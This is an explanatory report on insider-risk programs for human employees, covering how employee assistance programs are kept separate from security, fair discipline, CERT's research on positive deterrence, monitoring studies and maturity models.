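The Department of Justice doesn't let counselors or administrators in its employee assistance program (EAP) supervise, or report to, the person who runs its personnel security program. It keeps EAP records in a separate system, labels paper files with case numbers instead of names, and normally destroys records three years after the last session. Counselors can't email a client without the client's consent, because users of the department's computer system have no expectation of privacy. A company that monitors email and web use may likewise record who contacted the EAP unless it excludes that traffic.

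There is also a legal reason for the separation. In an informal letter, the EEOC (2007) explained that an EAP counselor may ask employees about their medical conditions if the counselor doesn't act for the employer, must keep the answers from decision makers and has no power over employment decisions. A counselor who also sat on the hub would have trouble meeting any of these conditions. The psychologist who advises the hub should therefore not be the EAP counselor, and should tell employees plainly that he or she works for the company.

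The hub would gain little from a list of EAP clients. In the invented company of 5,000 people, five were on course to do serious harm. If 6% of staff used the EAP in a year, it would have 300 clients. Even if the five were three times as likely as average to use it, only about one of the 300 would be a real case, compared with about one in 26 of the people flagged by the hub's ordinary screen. Employees would also have good reason to avoid the EAP once they learned that the hub had the list.

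A hub can still properly learn some things from an EAP:

- **Overall use.** The provider can report how many employees came and for what kinds of problems, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone.
- **Attendance, with consent.** The employee signs a release for a stated purpose. Attendance doesn't show that the person is safe, and a refusal to sign doesn't show that they are dangerous.
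- **Warnings of danger.** These should follow the exceptions that the counselor explained to the client.
- **General advice.** A counselor can suggest how to approach someone in distress without revealing whether that person is a client.

### Matching the help to the problem

Counseling won't pay off a debt or make an unreasonable workload smaller. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), in its security training, recommends responses that reduce risk while also helping the individual. Several kinds of help are available besides counseling:

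| Problem | Response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debt or a sudden loss of income | Financial counseling | The manager learns details they don't need |
| A dispute between colleagues | Mediation by someone neither of them works for | The company uses it for threats or harassment, which it should investigate |
| Illness, bereavement or a sick relative | Leave or different hours | Nobody stays in touch with the employee |
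| Too much work, or work that is too dull | Fewer tasks, extra help or a more varied job | The extra work lands on one colleague |
| A broken relationship with a manager | Transfer to another team | The new job is worse, so the move feels like a punishment |
| Exhaustion that makes serious mistakes likely | A temporary reduction of access | The limit has no end date |
| Coming back after treatment or a long absence | A supported return, with gradual duties and regular talks | Access comes back before the person is ready, or doesn't come back at all |

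In *Advancing an Organizational Health Perspective for Insider Threat Prevention and Management*, Nguyen, Allen and Parsons (2023) argue that fair treatment and reasonable workloads make insider harm less likely. They cite research linking excessive demands to stress and retaliation, and unchallenging work to misbehavior by high performers. Most of this research is about ordinary workplace misconduct rather than insider cases. Their argument for employee assistance programs is weaker, since it relies partly on programs that reduced people's support for violence by building self-esteem and empathy.

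### Limiting access without punishing someone

In this invented example, Dana manages customer databases at a payments company. Her mother is dying, she sleeps about four hours a night, and she has twice run a command on the wrong database. Nobody suspects her of anything. She tells her manager that she is worried about making a worse mistake.

They agree that for three weeks she will be able to read live data but not change or delete it. A colleague takes her on-call nights, and the company keeps paying her usual on-call allowance. The manager writes a note recording what has changed, the two mistakes that led to it, and the end date. The note doesn't mention her mother, and the manager keeps it out of her personnel file. IT security learns only which permissions to change and for how long.

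They also decide at the start that, within the three weeks, Dana will complete two database changes with a colleague watching. Her access then returns automatically on the end date unless the manager gives written reasons to extend the limit. Those reasons must concern her work since the limit began, HR must agree, and Dana can object. Without an automatic end, an anxious manager could leave the limit in place by doing nothing.

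US disability law provides a useful check on limits imposed because of someone's health. According to the EEOC's letter, an employer can remove an employee with a disability from a job if the person poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm to health or safety that a reasonable adjustment can't remove or reduce. The employer must consider how long the risk will last and how severe, likely and imminent the harm is. It must also look at what the person can safely do now, without relying on stereotypes about a condition. A fear that a depressed engineer might leak code wouldn't meet this test. Dana's limit is much smaller than removal from a job, and it is based on two mistakes that anyone could check.

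A company that suspects theft should cut off access under its security rules and explain that this is a security measure. If it describes the cutoff as support, employees who see this will distrust the next real offer of help. The company can also make temporary access limits more routine by pausing high-level access for everyone who is away for more than two weeks, including executives, so that colleagues can't conclude much from a pause.

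### Do EAPs work?

Few employees use employee assistance programs (EAPs). Siddiqui, Mencia Ledo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing barriers to employee assistance program utilization*, cite usage rates as low as 1.2% in Canada and 6% in the United States, though both figures come from studies more than ten years old. They also interviewed 30 people who had never used an EAP, whose reasons included not knowing what the service offered, doubts about its quality, and fear of judgment at work.

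The best-known controlled study is *Impact of Employee Assistance Services on Depression, Anxiety, and Risky Alcohol Use* (Richmond, Pampel and colleagues, 2016), which compared 156 Colorado state employees who used the EAP with 188 who didn't. The study was quasi-experimental: the researchers matched people on factors such as mood and work problems instead of assigning them at random. About six months later, depression and anxiety had fallen more among EAP users, which seemed to explain why they also missed less work and concentrated better. Risky drinking didn't fall any more than in the comparison group, even though EAPs began as a service for alcohol problems. Time cards from the same project showed 4.8% to 6.5% fewer hours lost to illness each month.

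Ten years later, the Colorado program commissioned a repeat, OMNI Institute's *Impact of Employee Assistance Services on Workplace Outcomes* (2024). Depression and anxiety again improved more among EAP users, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, but there was no detectable effect on any work outcome. One possible reason is that 38% of the comparison group were now getting professional help elsewhere, up from 22% in the first study. That would make the EAP look less useful than it is. On the other hand, people often call a counselor when things are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. Matching can't fully correct for this.

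*The Effects of an Employee Assistance Program on Productivity at Work* (Zieringer and Zapf, 2024) found better productivity among EAP clients and valued the difference at up to $15,600 a year per client. Clients who needed many sessions in the first four weeks did worse, probably because they had more serious problems.

| Study | EAP users and comparison group | Improved more among EAP users | No clear benefit |
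|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond and colleagues | 156 and 188 | Depression, anxiety, absence, concentration | Risky drinking |
| OMNI Institute | 141 and 141 | Depression (0.27 standard deviations), anxiety (0.29) | Absence, concentration, distress at work |
| Zieringer and Zapf | 73 and 134 | Productivity after four weeks and six months | Absence, heart rate |

*A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions* found no consistent evidence that employee assistance programs (EAPs) reduce substance use.

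None of these studies measured theft, leaks or sabotage, so they can't show whether EAPs prevent insider incidents. The closest outcome is workplace accidents. Akanbi and colleagues, in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of employer‐led interventions for drug misuse*, found two studies of EAPs and accidents. In one, injuries fell after an employer introduced an EAP. The other found a link between EAPs and injuries that caused no lost work, but not between EAPs and more serious injuries.

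Testing directly whether an employee assistance program (EAP) reduces insider harm would require a very large trial. If one employee in a thousand did serious harm and an EAP halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. EAPs seem to help people who are anxious or depressed, which is a better reason to offer them than a possible reduction in insider harm.

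### Reliability programs for nuclear work

Since the 1960s, the US military has run a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. Members must report health and personal problems that could affect reliability, both their own and each other's. A commander, with medical advice, can take someone off nuclear duties during treatment and return them to those duties afterwards.

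Dana's arrangement is similar, except that Dana could talk to a counselor without the company knowing, while the reliability program passes relevant medical information to the official who decides about duties. Sharing this information is easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for customer databases, because a single missed case could be catastrophic, but it also gives members a reason to hide a problem. It is hard to tell how much harm the program has prevented, because no comparable group handles nuclear weapons without it.

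Local commanders can make such a program harsher than its designers intended. *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting 20th Air Force*, a RAND study of the force that operates America's land-based nuclear missiles, reports that the Air Force removed local reliability policies that went against the program's spirit. A commander might add restrictions because letting an unreliable person work with a missile is a much worse mistake than sidelining a reliable one.

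American nuclear power plants give employees who seek help more privacy than the military does. Federal rules require plant operators to offer a confidential employee assistance program (EAP) and bar them from demanding the names of employees who seek help on their own. Counselors must still tell managers about anyone who is likely to harm themselves or others, or whose addiction is likely to leave them impaired at work again. A company with dangerous systems could adopt this model more easily than the military's.

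Losing duties doesn't have to end a career. In programs that required clinicians with substance problems to get treatment, 80% to 90% of participants finished and most returned to work, according to the workplace interventions review. They probably had a strong incentive to finish, and the figures exclude anyone who kept a problem hidden.

### Fear of losing a career

About 60% to 70% of US military personnel with mental health problems don't seek mental health services, according to Military Health System figures cited in *Air Force physician committed to pilot advocacy* (Patterson, 2024). Patterson describes fear for one's career as prevalent, though the figure also includes people who don't seek care for other reasons. A 2010 Defense Department task force, cited by the Government Accountability Office, concluded that stigma makes service members less willing to seek care. In aviation,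 a committee set up by the FAA reported in April 2024 that people with medical certificates hide mental health problems for reasons including culture, fear and a lack of trust, according to DVIDS, the military's media service.

Pilots call this "lie to fly". The fear may be somewhat exaggerated, since most military aviators who get mental health treatment receive medical approval to fly again. But even a short grounding is a loss, and a pilot can't know how long it will last.

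One response is to offer help that leaves no record. *Ramstein Airmen Work Together to Change 'Lie to Fly' Culture*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes 32 trained aircrew members at Ramstein Air Base in Germany who offer their peers confidential talks. Peer support may reach people who would never see a doctor, but it can't replace treatment for a serious illness.

Employers can also give everyone an appointment, so that nobody stands out by going. Fletke, Millstein and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Scheduled Employee Assistance Program Meetings on Resident Utilization*, studied this among trainee doctors at a Maryland hospital. The hospital booked a first session during protected work time, let trainees cancel, and didn't tell their training programs who went. Of the trainees with a booked session, 74% attended at least one, compared with 32% of those without. Well-being did not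 differ between the two groups, and only 42 people answered the survey, a response rate of 17%. In a separate survey of new trainees, 39% of respondents had worried about confidentiality before starting, but 90% had expected trouble finding the time. Employers can fix the time problem fairly easily by giving people an hour off.

Training employees to seek help has had modest results. *Effectiveness of a Brief Internet-Based Workplace Training Program to Support Help Seeking*, a 2026 randomized trial, found a small immediate rise in people's intention to get professional help. By six months about three-quarters of participants had dropped out, and the trial showed no change in behavior. An earlier trial, described in *Effects of Interventions to Improve Help-Seeking Related to Mental Health Among Workers*, compared two workplace courses. Both made employees more willing to seek help, but the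 effect of only one lasted six months.

Leaders also try to persuade people to seek help. A commentary from Edwards Air Force Base argues that avoiding help is a far greater risk than "any temporary limitation". This argument depends on employees believing that the limitation is temporary. A company could publish how many employees got their full access back and how long it took, if enough people have had limitations that the figures wouldn't identify anyone.

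## Balancing punishment and support

Most insider-risk programs rely mainly on command-and-control: rules, technical limits, monitoring, and punishment for violations. Researchers at CERT want programs to add positive deterrence, meaning workplace practices that give employees reasons to act in the organization's interest. Examples include counseling, fair pay, honest explanations, and managers who listen. CERT's own evidence that these practices reduce insider harm is limited, but better studies of ordinary workplaces support parts of the argument, especially about fairness.

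### CERT's argument

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) accept that controls are necessary and object only to relying on them too heavily. Tight restrictions hinder people's work, and punishment usually comes after the damage. Heavy use of both can also alienate employees, some of whom then steal or commit sabotage.

The alternative centers on perceived organizational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values them, treats them fairly and cares about their well-being. People who think their employer treats them well tend to feel they owe something in return, while people who feel mistreated may look for ways to retaliate. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which fair treatment contributed most to employees' sense of support. Fair treatment includes fair pay and rewards (distributive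 justice), fair procedures (procedural justice), and respectful, informative treatment when a decision affects someone (interactional justice). Help also makes employees feel more supported when it is voluntary. For example, an employee will probably give a manager more credit for offering leave than for granting leave the contract promised.

A later paper, *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (Moore, Cassidy and colleagues, 2018), calls this a missing dimension of most organizations' defenses. It might have helped in CERT's case of the software engineer who took her agency's source code after learning that it planned to demote her. But many people with unsupportive employers steal nothing, so the argument needs evidence beyond the cases that fit it.

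### Three incidents, 23 organizations and a simulation

CERT first studied three incidents in which disgruntled insiders deliberately caused harm. Raters used public sources to score each person from −2 to +2 on engagement with the job, connection with coworkers and perceived organizational support in an early, middle and late period. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one. All three measures tended to fall over time.

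This shows very little, as Moore and colleagues largely concede. They chose incidents that grew out of disgruntlement, so the insiders were unlikely to have felt well supported. The raters also knew the outcome of each case and had no comparison group of unhappy employees who did no harm. The size of the effect is also unclear, since the report's summary describes support as low but not necessarily extreme, while its conclusion calls it extremely negative.

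The researchers then surveyed the Open Source Insider Threat group, whose members run insider-risk programs at about 100 organizations. In August 2016 they got usable answers from one person at each of 23 organizations. Employees are unlikely to admit to sabotage, so the researchers asked these practitioners to estimate how often cyber theft and sabotage happened at their organization, and how supported and fairly treated its employees generally felt.

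Organizations with higher support had less misbehavior. An organization one point higher on the support scale scored about one point lower on misbehavior (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). The slope for fairness was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.12). Moore and colleagues describe fairness as having the weaker correlation, but they report no correlation coefficients, and a shallower slope doesn't by itself mean a weaker correlation.

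Both results are statistically significant, but they depend on one person's guesses about a whole workforce. A practitioner who disliked the company could easily have rated it badly on everything. Only 22% of the 23 practitioners answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They recruited through a trusted network instead of sampling at random. They say the result may not hold for other organizations and doesn't show that support causes better behavior. The cause could run the other way, for instance if a company tightens its rules after a theft and employees then feel less supported.

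The last piece of evidence is a simulation of an organization with about 1,000 employees. Moore, in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, sets out the main assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Employees satisfied with the organization | 55% |
| Employees who are disgruntled | 18% |
| Satisfied employees who become dissatisfied | 10% a month |
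| Disgruntled employees who start an attack | 0.2% a year |
| Minor misbehavior by a satisfied employee | One act every two months, costing $500 |
| Minor misbehavior by a dissatisfied employee | Four times as often |
| Cost of a serious insider incident | $1 million |

The model has about 150 disgruntled employees at any time. At 0.002 incidents per disgruntled employee per year, they cause 0.3 incidents a year, or six over 20 years. Moore then supposes that satisfied employees become dissatisfied half as fast and that dissatisfied employees recover 50% faster. With these changes, incidents fall by half, and yearly costs fall from $6 million to $4.5 million.

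In the model, a fixed share of disgruntled employees attack, so reducing the number of disgruntled employees necessarily reduces incidents. Moore says the result shouldn't surprise anyone, given how simple the model is, and expects resistance when organizations try to put positive incentives into practice. The improvement is also ambitious, because the 55% figure comes from a survey of US federal employees in which satisfaction had barely moved for several years.

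Little of the savings comes from preventing insider attacks. At 0.3 incidents a year, serious incidents cost $300,000, or 5% of the $6 million. Halving them saves $150,000, and the other $1.35 million in savings comes from reducing minor misbehavior. If the assumptions are roughly right, a company would have good reason to treat its employees better even if doing so prevented no thefts of trade secrets.

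### A pay cut in three factories

A much stronger study, *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), measured actual losses. A manufacturer that had lost two large contracts cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants to avoid layoffs. Greenberg chose at random which of the two would get a full explanation. At that plant, the company president spent about 90 minutes apologizing, showing workers charts of the company's cash flow and answering questions. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes and offered to take one or two questions before catching a plane. A third plant kept its normal pay.

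Every week, staff from headquarters counted the tools and supplies that nobody could account for. They didn't know what Greenberg expected to find.

| Plant | Inventory missing during the pay cut | Resignations during the pay cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, brief explanation | 8.9% | 12 |
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 1 |
| No pay cut | 3.7% | 0 |

Losses at the three plants did not differ significantly before the cut or after normal pay returned. During the cut, the fully informed workers lost as much pay as the others, but the extra theft at their plant was about three-fifths smaller (3.2 of 5.2 percentage points). These workers didn't report feeling less fairly paid than before.

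The study's main weakness is that each condition had only one plant. If workers at one plant were already more tolerant of stealing, that could explain part of the difference. Greenberg couldn't trace losses to individuals, so nobody knows whether the people who felt cheated were the ones who stole. The full explanation combined better information, more remorse and a more senior speaker, and any of these might have made the difference.

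*Stealing in the Name of Justice* (Greenberg, 1993) later tested the idea in an experiment with students who were paid for a task. According to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students who got a curt explanation of their pay were more likely to take extra money than those who got a full one.

Other research on theft is more mixed. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, found less observed theft where employees thought procedures were fair and where they saw stealing as deviant. Fair pay, respectful treatment and job satisfaction didn't explain a significant amount of the variation in theft. Sieh (1987), in *Garment Workers*, interviewed 16 retired workers and found no link between theft and feelings of unfair treatment. Workers with a complaint either did nothing or took it to the boss. Sixteen people's recollections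 can't outweigh the factory study, but they are a reminder that most people with a grievance don't steal.

These studies all concern tools, food and small sums of money. It seems reasonable to expect that a badly explained pay cut would also make an engineer more willing to take source code to a competitor, but the studies don't test that.

### When monitoring backfires

CERT also claims that controls can make things worse, and monitoring is the control that researchers have tested most directly. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees for *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022). Monitored employees were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could be because companies monitor people more closely where rule-breaking is common.

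To find out, the researchers gave another 200 employees a set of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who were told they were being monitored cheated more. Thiel and colleagues explain this as a loss of personal responsibility, since monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. Fair treatment weakened the effect, and monitored participants cheated less when the administrator was respectful and paid them the promised reward.

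A one-off task doesn't represent a job well, because participants had little to lose, while an engineer who copies trade secrets risks a career and possibly prison. Thiel and colleagues also accept that monitoring can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers. Insider-risk programs should probably keep monitoring narrow. Logging every copy of a model's weights guards against a specific act that nearly everyone recognizes as serious. Taking screenshots of every employee's desktop every ten minutes, as one company in the article does, mostly shows employees that their employer doesn't trust them.

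How managers use the data matters too. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which performance fell and misbehavior rose when supervisors used monitoring for control. It contrasts this with using the data for feedback that helps employees develop. An insider-risk program can't easily use its data for such feedback, because it should keep that data out of performance reviews.

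### Threats of punishment and security rules

Punishment seems to have some effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) pooled earlier studies and found that sanctions reduce violations overall, with a stronger link for malicious violations. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) compared many possible influences on whether employees follow security policies. It found that rewards and punishments had a relatively weak connection with compliance, while employees' attitudes and personal norms had a stronger one.

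The two reviews are compatible. Most people follow security rules because they think they should, so harsher penalties give them little extra reason to comply. Harsher penalties may do more to deter the few who are considering something malicious. But much of the underlying research relies on what people say they intend to do or would do in an imagined situation, and people who would steal may not answer honestly.

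A newer survey raises a problem for CERT. Safa and Abroshan (2025), in *The Effect of Organizational Factors on the Mitigation of Information Security Insider Threats*, analyzed 482 questionnaires from employees of several British companies. Job satisfaction, job security, emotional commitment to the employer, a sense of obligation to it, security training and personal norms all went with better attitudes toward preventing insider threats. Perceived organizational support, the factor that CERT puts first, had no significant effect. (One line in the results names job satisfaction as the factor that failed, but the abstract and the rest of the text point to support.)

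This weakens CERT's case but falls far short of refuting it. Support probably works partly by making people more satisfied and committed, so a model that already includes satisfaction and commitment may leave little for support to explain. The survey also measured attitudes and intentions, not incidents. Nguyen and colleagues cite a large review of earlier research that links organizational support to less counterproductive behavior at work. The restaurant and British surveys also differ in their results on job satisfaction. Fair treatment in some form has the most consistent evidence behind it, and it would be a mistake to build a program around one scale.

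### The case for being stricter

Some insiders are unlikely to respond to support. A person who took the job on behalf of a foreign government is already loyal to that government, and an employee who sells secrets for money may accept a raise and keep selling. An ideologue may like the manager, think the pay is fair and still leak documents out of conviction.

CERT says positive deterrence is meant for disgruntled insiders and should be used alongside controls. Access limits and monitoring remain the main defense against a planted spy. But the categories overlap. Two of the three insiders CERT discusses betrayed their country as well as their employer, and both seem to have felt unsupported. Their grievances may have led to the betrayal or served as an excuse for it. A credible internal channel for objections might also keep some ideologues from leaking, though not those who want the company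 to stop what it is doing entirely.

Support can matter a great deal to an employee under coercion. Suppose a blackmailer has already made someone hand over one document. If that person expects to be fired for it, they have a strong reason to hand over a second rather than report the blackmail. A company could promise to protect employees who come forward early and to count the disclosure strongly in their favor. It shouldn't promise complete immunity, because a real thief who feared discovery could then falsely claim to have been blackmailed.

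Another objection is that rules lose their force when nobody enforces them. Jack Teixeira's supervisors told him twice to stop looking for intelligence he didn't need, but he kept his access and soon started again. Nobody seems to have done much to support him either, but a program that answers every violation with a sympathetic conversation could have the same result. A sensible program would respond to every violation and keep most responses mild. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. A short access restriction after every ignored instruction would probably do more than a threat of dismissal that managers are too reluctant to carry out.

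Leniency can also look like favoritism. If a company quietly sends its best researcher to counseling for copying restricted files to a home computer, but fires a contractor for the same thing, the other contractors will notice. People seem to care a lot about how they are treated compared with others. In an experiment described in CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less*, participants earned either 5 or 25 cents for each correct answer they reported. When everyone knew about both rates, the people earning 5 cents cheated more often, although each lie earned them less.

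An organization can avoid this by deciding on help and discipline separately. The researcher and the contractor should get the same offer of counseling and the same penalty. If illness or a family crisis can justify leniency, the organization should include that in its written policy and apply it to contractors too.

Finally, support costs money. Brightmine's *Higher Wages Could Mean Lower Employee Theft, Study Says* reports on research linking higher pay in retail to less theft, but the savings may not cover the full cost of the raise, so a company would need other reasons to pay more, such as keeping good staff. Explaining a decision properly costs much less than a raise, and the president in Greenberg's study spent only about an hour and a half on it.

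### Making discipline fair

CERT's survey measures fairness partly by asking whether managers make decisions without bias, hear employees' concerns, apply decisions consistently and let people appeal. A disciplinary process can be designed to do all of these. The safeguards below protect innocent employees, and if CERT is right about fairness, they may also leave fewer people with a grievance.

#### A graduated scale of responses

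A company can write down in advance what usually follows from each kind of violation. The details will vary, but a scale might look like this:

| What happened | Usual consequence | Help or repair |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake, reported promptly | None | Fix whatever made the mistake easy |
| A knowing shortcut with no intent to harm | A reminder, with a note that expires after a year | Remove the obstacle that prompted it |
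| The same violation again after a clear instruction | A written warning and narrower access for a fixed period | Ask about workload, stress and disputes |
| Deliberately getting around a control, or looking through data without a work reason | Formal discipline, up to dismissal | Offer counseling, whatever the outcome |
| Theft, sabotage or a serious threat | Immediate loss of access, then dismissal and possibly a police report if the facts hold up | Give the employee a named contact for questions during the case |

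Ben, the circuit designer in the earlier example, emailed design files to himself because the remote login was too slow. If the hub confirmed his explanation, he would get a reminder and the company would fix the login. If he did it again after the login was fixed, he would get a warning.

Organizations shouldn't apply a scale of responses automatically. An employee who emails out the company's entire chip design deserves a stronger response than one who emails a single harmless diagram, even if their motives were the same. Anyone who chooses a harsher or more lenient response than the scale recommends should write down why.

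#### Different people for help and discipline

Ruth, Ben's manager, can move his deadlines and suggest counseling. She shouldn't decide his penalty, because he is already angry with her about a promotion. Even without that history, Ben might tell her less about his father's illness if she could use what he said in a disciplinary decision.

The hub should establish the facts, and an HR manager from outside Ben's department could then choose the penalty with advice from security. A small company where one person has to do several of these jobs could pay an outside HR adviser to make disciplinary decisions.

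#### Notice and a chance to answer

Before deciding on a penalty, the company should tell the employee in writing what it thinks happened and which rule it thinks they broke. It should describe the evidence without identifying a confidential reporter, and give the employee a few days to respond. The employee should be able to bring a colleague or adviser to any meeting.

In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court required something similar for public employees whom the government can dismiss only for cause. They must get notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to tell their side before they lose the job. The ruling doesn't bind private companies, but these steps are a sensible minimum for them too.

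If security staff worry that notice would let a thief destroy evidence, the company can preserve the logs and, if the risk is high enough, suspend access before it tells the employee anything. It should describe the suspension as temporary, set a date to review it and keep paying the employee. It can then give notice within days.

#### A search for innocent explanations

Investigators who suspect someone tend to notice facts that fit the suspicion. One member of the hub should therefore have the job of looking for evidence against the suspicion. That person might ask whether the employee's job required the download, whether someone else could have used the login, and whether colleagues did the same thing without being flagged. The file should record every check, including those that found nothing.

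Most flagged employees are innocent, so a search for innocent explanations would usually succeed. It also helps in the rare case of real theft, because a thief will find it harder to come up with a new excuse if the hub has already checked the obvious ones.

#### Appeal

An employee should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the case and can reverse the decision. A reversal must restore access, correct the personnel file and make up lost pay. Otherwise the employee could win the appeal and still lose a promotion because of the original decision.

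The company should set a short deadline for deciding appeals, perhaps two weeks for a minor penalty. An appeal that takes four months is of little use to someone whose access is restricted for three months. The person hearing the appeal should also be able to consider whether the rule was reasonable, since an employee may have broken it only because nobody could do the job while following it.

#### Published outcomes

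Employees mostly hear about discipline through rumor, and the worst stories spread the most. A company could publish a short yearly summary of outcomes. It might show that of 60 referrals, 51 ended without action, six in a reminder, two in a warning and one in dismissal, and that one of two appeals succeeded. Such a summary might surprise employees who assume that every report ends in dismissal.

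The summary should also compare penalties for the same violation across ranks. If executives get reminders for sharing a password while junior staff get warnings, the figures will show it, and the experiment with unequal pay suggests that employees will resent the difference. The company should fix the inconsistency before publishing the figures, rather than keep them secret to avoid embarrassment.

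A company with few cases could combine several years of data or group the more serious penalties together to avoid identifying anyone. The summary doesn't show how many violations went unnoticed, so it can't measure how well the program prevents harm.

### Pairing controls with supports

CERT suggests combining controls and supports in what it calls balanced defense bundles. In each bundle, the support is meant to offset a particular drawback of the control. CERT's examples pair monitoring with more say for employees over their work, sanctions with a confidential grievance procedure, and investigations with a search for evidence that the suspicion is wrong. A company could extend the idea to other controls:

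| Control | Support to pair with it | Drawback it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of downloads | Employees help decide what the company monitors and can see their own data | Feeling watched and distrusted |
| Sanctions for breaking rules | A confidential way to complain about a rule or a manager | Resentment with no outlet |
| Investigations | A hub member who looks for innocent explanations | Bias toward guilt |
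| A ban on using personal email for work | A fast, approved way to work remotely | Honest employees breaking the rule to get work done |
| Tighter access before layoffs or pay cuts | A full explanation from a senior executive, with time for questions | Anger at unexplained bad news |

The monitoring bundle has the most research behind it. Thiel and colleagues recommend letting employees help decide when monitoring is off-limits, and then keeping to those limits. Their example is Symphony, a messaging platform for financial firms, which lets managers monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and the law require. They also mention a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%. Employees who accept monitoring may be less inclined to look for ways around it, though acceptance doesn't show that they behave better.

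Employees can't have the final say on everything. A team that handles model weights might vote to stop logging who copies them, and the company would have to refuse. It could still let the team decide who sees the logs and how long to keep them. Asking for employees' opinions and then ignoring them all would probably be worse than never asking.

A bundle of controls and support can also fail because only half of it gets built. Security can usually switch on a monitoring tool within weeks, while a grievance procedure needs agreement from HR, lawyers and managers, which may take months. Employees who are monitored for months before they have a complaints process may conclude that the company was only serious about monitoring. Except in an emergency, the company should delay the control until the support is ready.

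## Maturity models for judging a program

A maturity model grades an insider-risk program by which practices it has in place and how well established they are. For example, two companies may each have a form for reporting worrying behavior, but few people at the first know it exists, while the second has an approved policy for it, trained staff who read the reports, and a yearly check that the process works. The second company's program is more mature, and its form is more likely to stay in use after a reorganization or the departure of the person who set it up.

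Maturity models come from software engineering, where capability maturity models graded suppliers on how they managed their work. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says the federal framework is modeled on that approach. An assessor typically looks for evidence of each practice on a list and converts the results into a level.

### The main models

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* (2018) is for federal agencies that want to go beyond the legal minimum. It has 19 elements in six groups:

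| Group | Elements | What an advanced program does |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1–4 | Has its own budget and direct access to the agency's leaders, measures its progress, keeps up with new laws and technology, and concentrates on the biggest risks |
| Program staff | 5–6 | Draws on several professions and keeps training its staff |
| Employee training | 7 | Trains the whole workforce, including people without clearances |
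| Access to information | 8–10 | Gets data from other offices and agencies on a schedule, and checks that each source is still useful |
| Monitoring | 11–13 | Covers unclassified systems too, plans monitoring into new ones, and has someone independent watch the program's own staff |
| Analysis and response | 14–19 | Uses data analysis, behavioral science and risk scores, shares concerns with other agencies, tracks cases and runs regular exercises |

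Despite its name, the framework has no maturity levels. Agencies choose the elements that suit them, and the task force doesn't formally assess them on their choices. A company could also borrow the elements that suit it. Independent checks on the hub's staff (element 13) and practice cases (element 19) would be useful almost anywhere.

CISA's evaluation tool, developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, produces a grade. CISA (2024) recommends it especially to small and mid-sized organizations without a security department. The tool is a PDF form with 67 questions about practices in three domains: program management (24 questions), personnel and training (12), and data collection and analysis (31). Another 39 questions cover how well established the practices are. The possible answers are Yes, Incomplete and No. According to CISA's *Insider Risk Management Program Evaluation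 (IRMPE) Self-Assessment User Guide* (2021), the evaluation takes about four hours, and one well-informed person can do it alone.

Each domain gets its own level:

- **Level 0, Incomplete.** At least one practice is missing or only partly in place.
- **Level 1, Performed.** The organization carries out every practice in the domain.
- **Level 2, Planned.** It also has a written plan, a policy and standards, and the people involved know their roles.
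- **Level 3, Managed.** The work has oversight, qualified staff and enough money, and someone manages the risks to it.
- **Level 4, Measured.** The organization regularly reviews whether the work is effective and follows the plan, and senior managers hear about problems.
- **Level 5, Defined.** Business units adapt a standard version to their own needs and share improvements.

To reach a level, an organization must answer Yes to every question for that level and all the levels below it. An Incomplete counts as a No.

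The seventh edition of CERT's Common Sense Guide (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends 22 practices, from listing critical assets to learning from past incidents, but has no maturity scale. For each practice, it names the departments to involve, the likely obstacles and some quick improvements. It also maps the practices to the task force's framework, so an organization can use the two together.

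The guide draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which the insider was convicted or found liable. Like the cases behind the critical path, these incidents cover only people who did harm, so they can't show how well the 22 practices prevent it. Technology companies are also a small part of the data, with 6.5% of the 1,515 victims that CERT sorted by industry in information technology, compared with 28% in finance and insurance.

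Industry groups have written models too. The *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024) from SIFMA, a trade association for American securities firms, sets out five stages: foundational, developing, enhancement, optimization and transformation. A firm at the foundational stage has basic controls and mostly reacts to incidents, while one at the transformation stage uses predictive analytics and adjusts its controls in real time.

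| Model | Intended user | Subjects covered | Scale | Who does the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force framework | Federal agencies with classified networks | Leadership, staff, training, data access, monitoring, analysis and response | None | Nobody formally; agencies choose elements |
| CISA evaluation | Any organization, especially smaller ones | Program management, training, data collection and analysis | Levels 0 to 5 in each domain | The organization itself |
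| CERT guide | Anyone building or improving a program | 22 technical and management practices | None | Nobody; it works as a checklist |
| SIFMA model | Financial firms | Controls, training, monitoring, response, links to wider risk management | Five stages | The firm, with outside help if it wants it |

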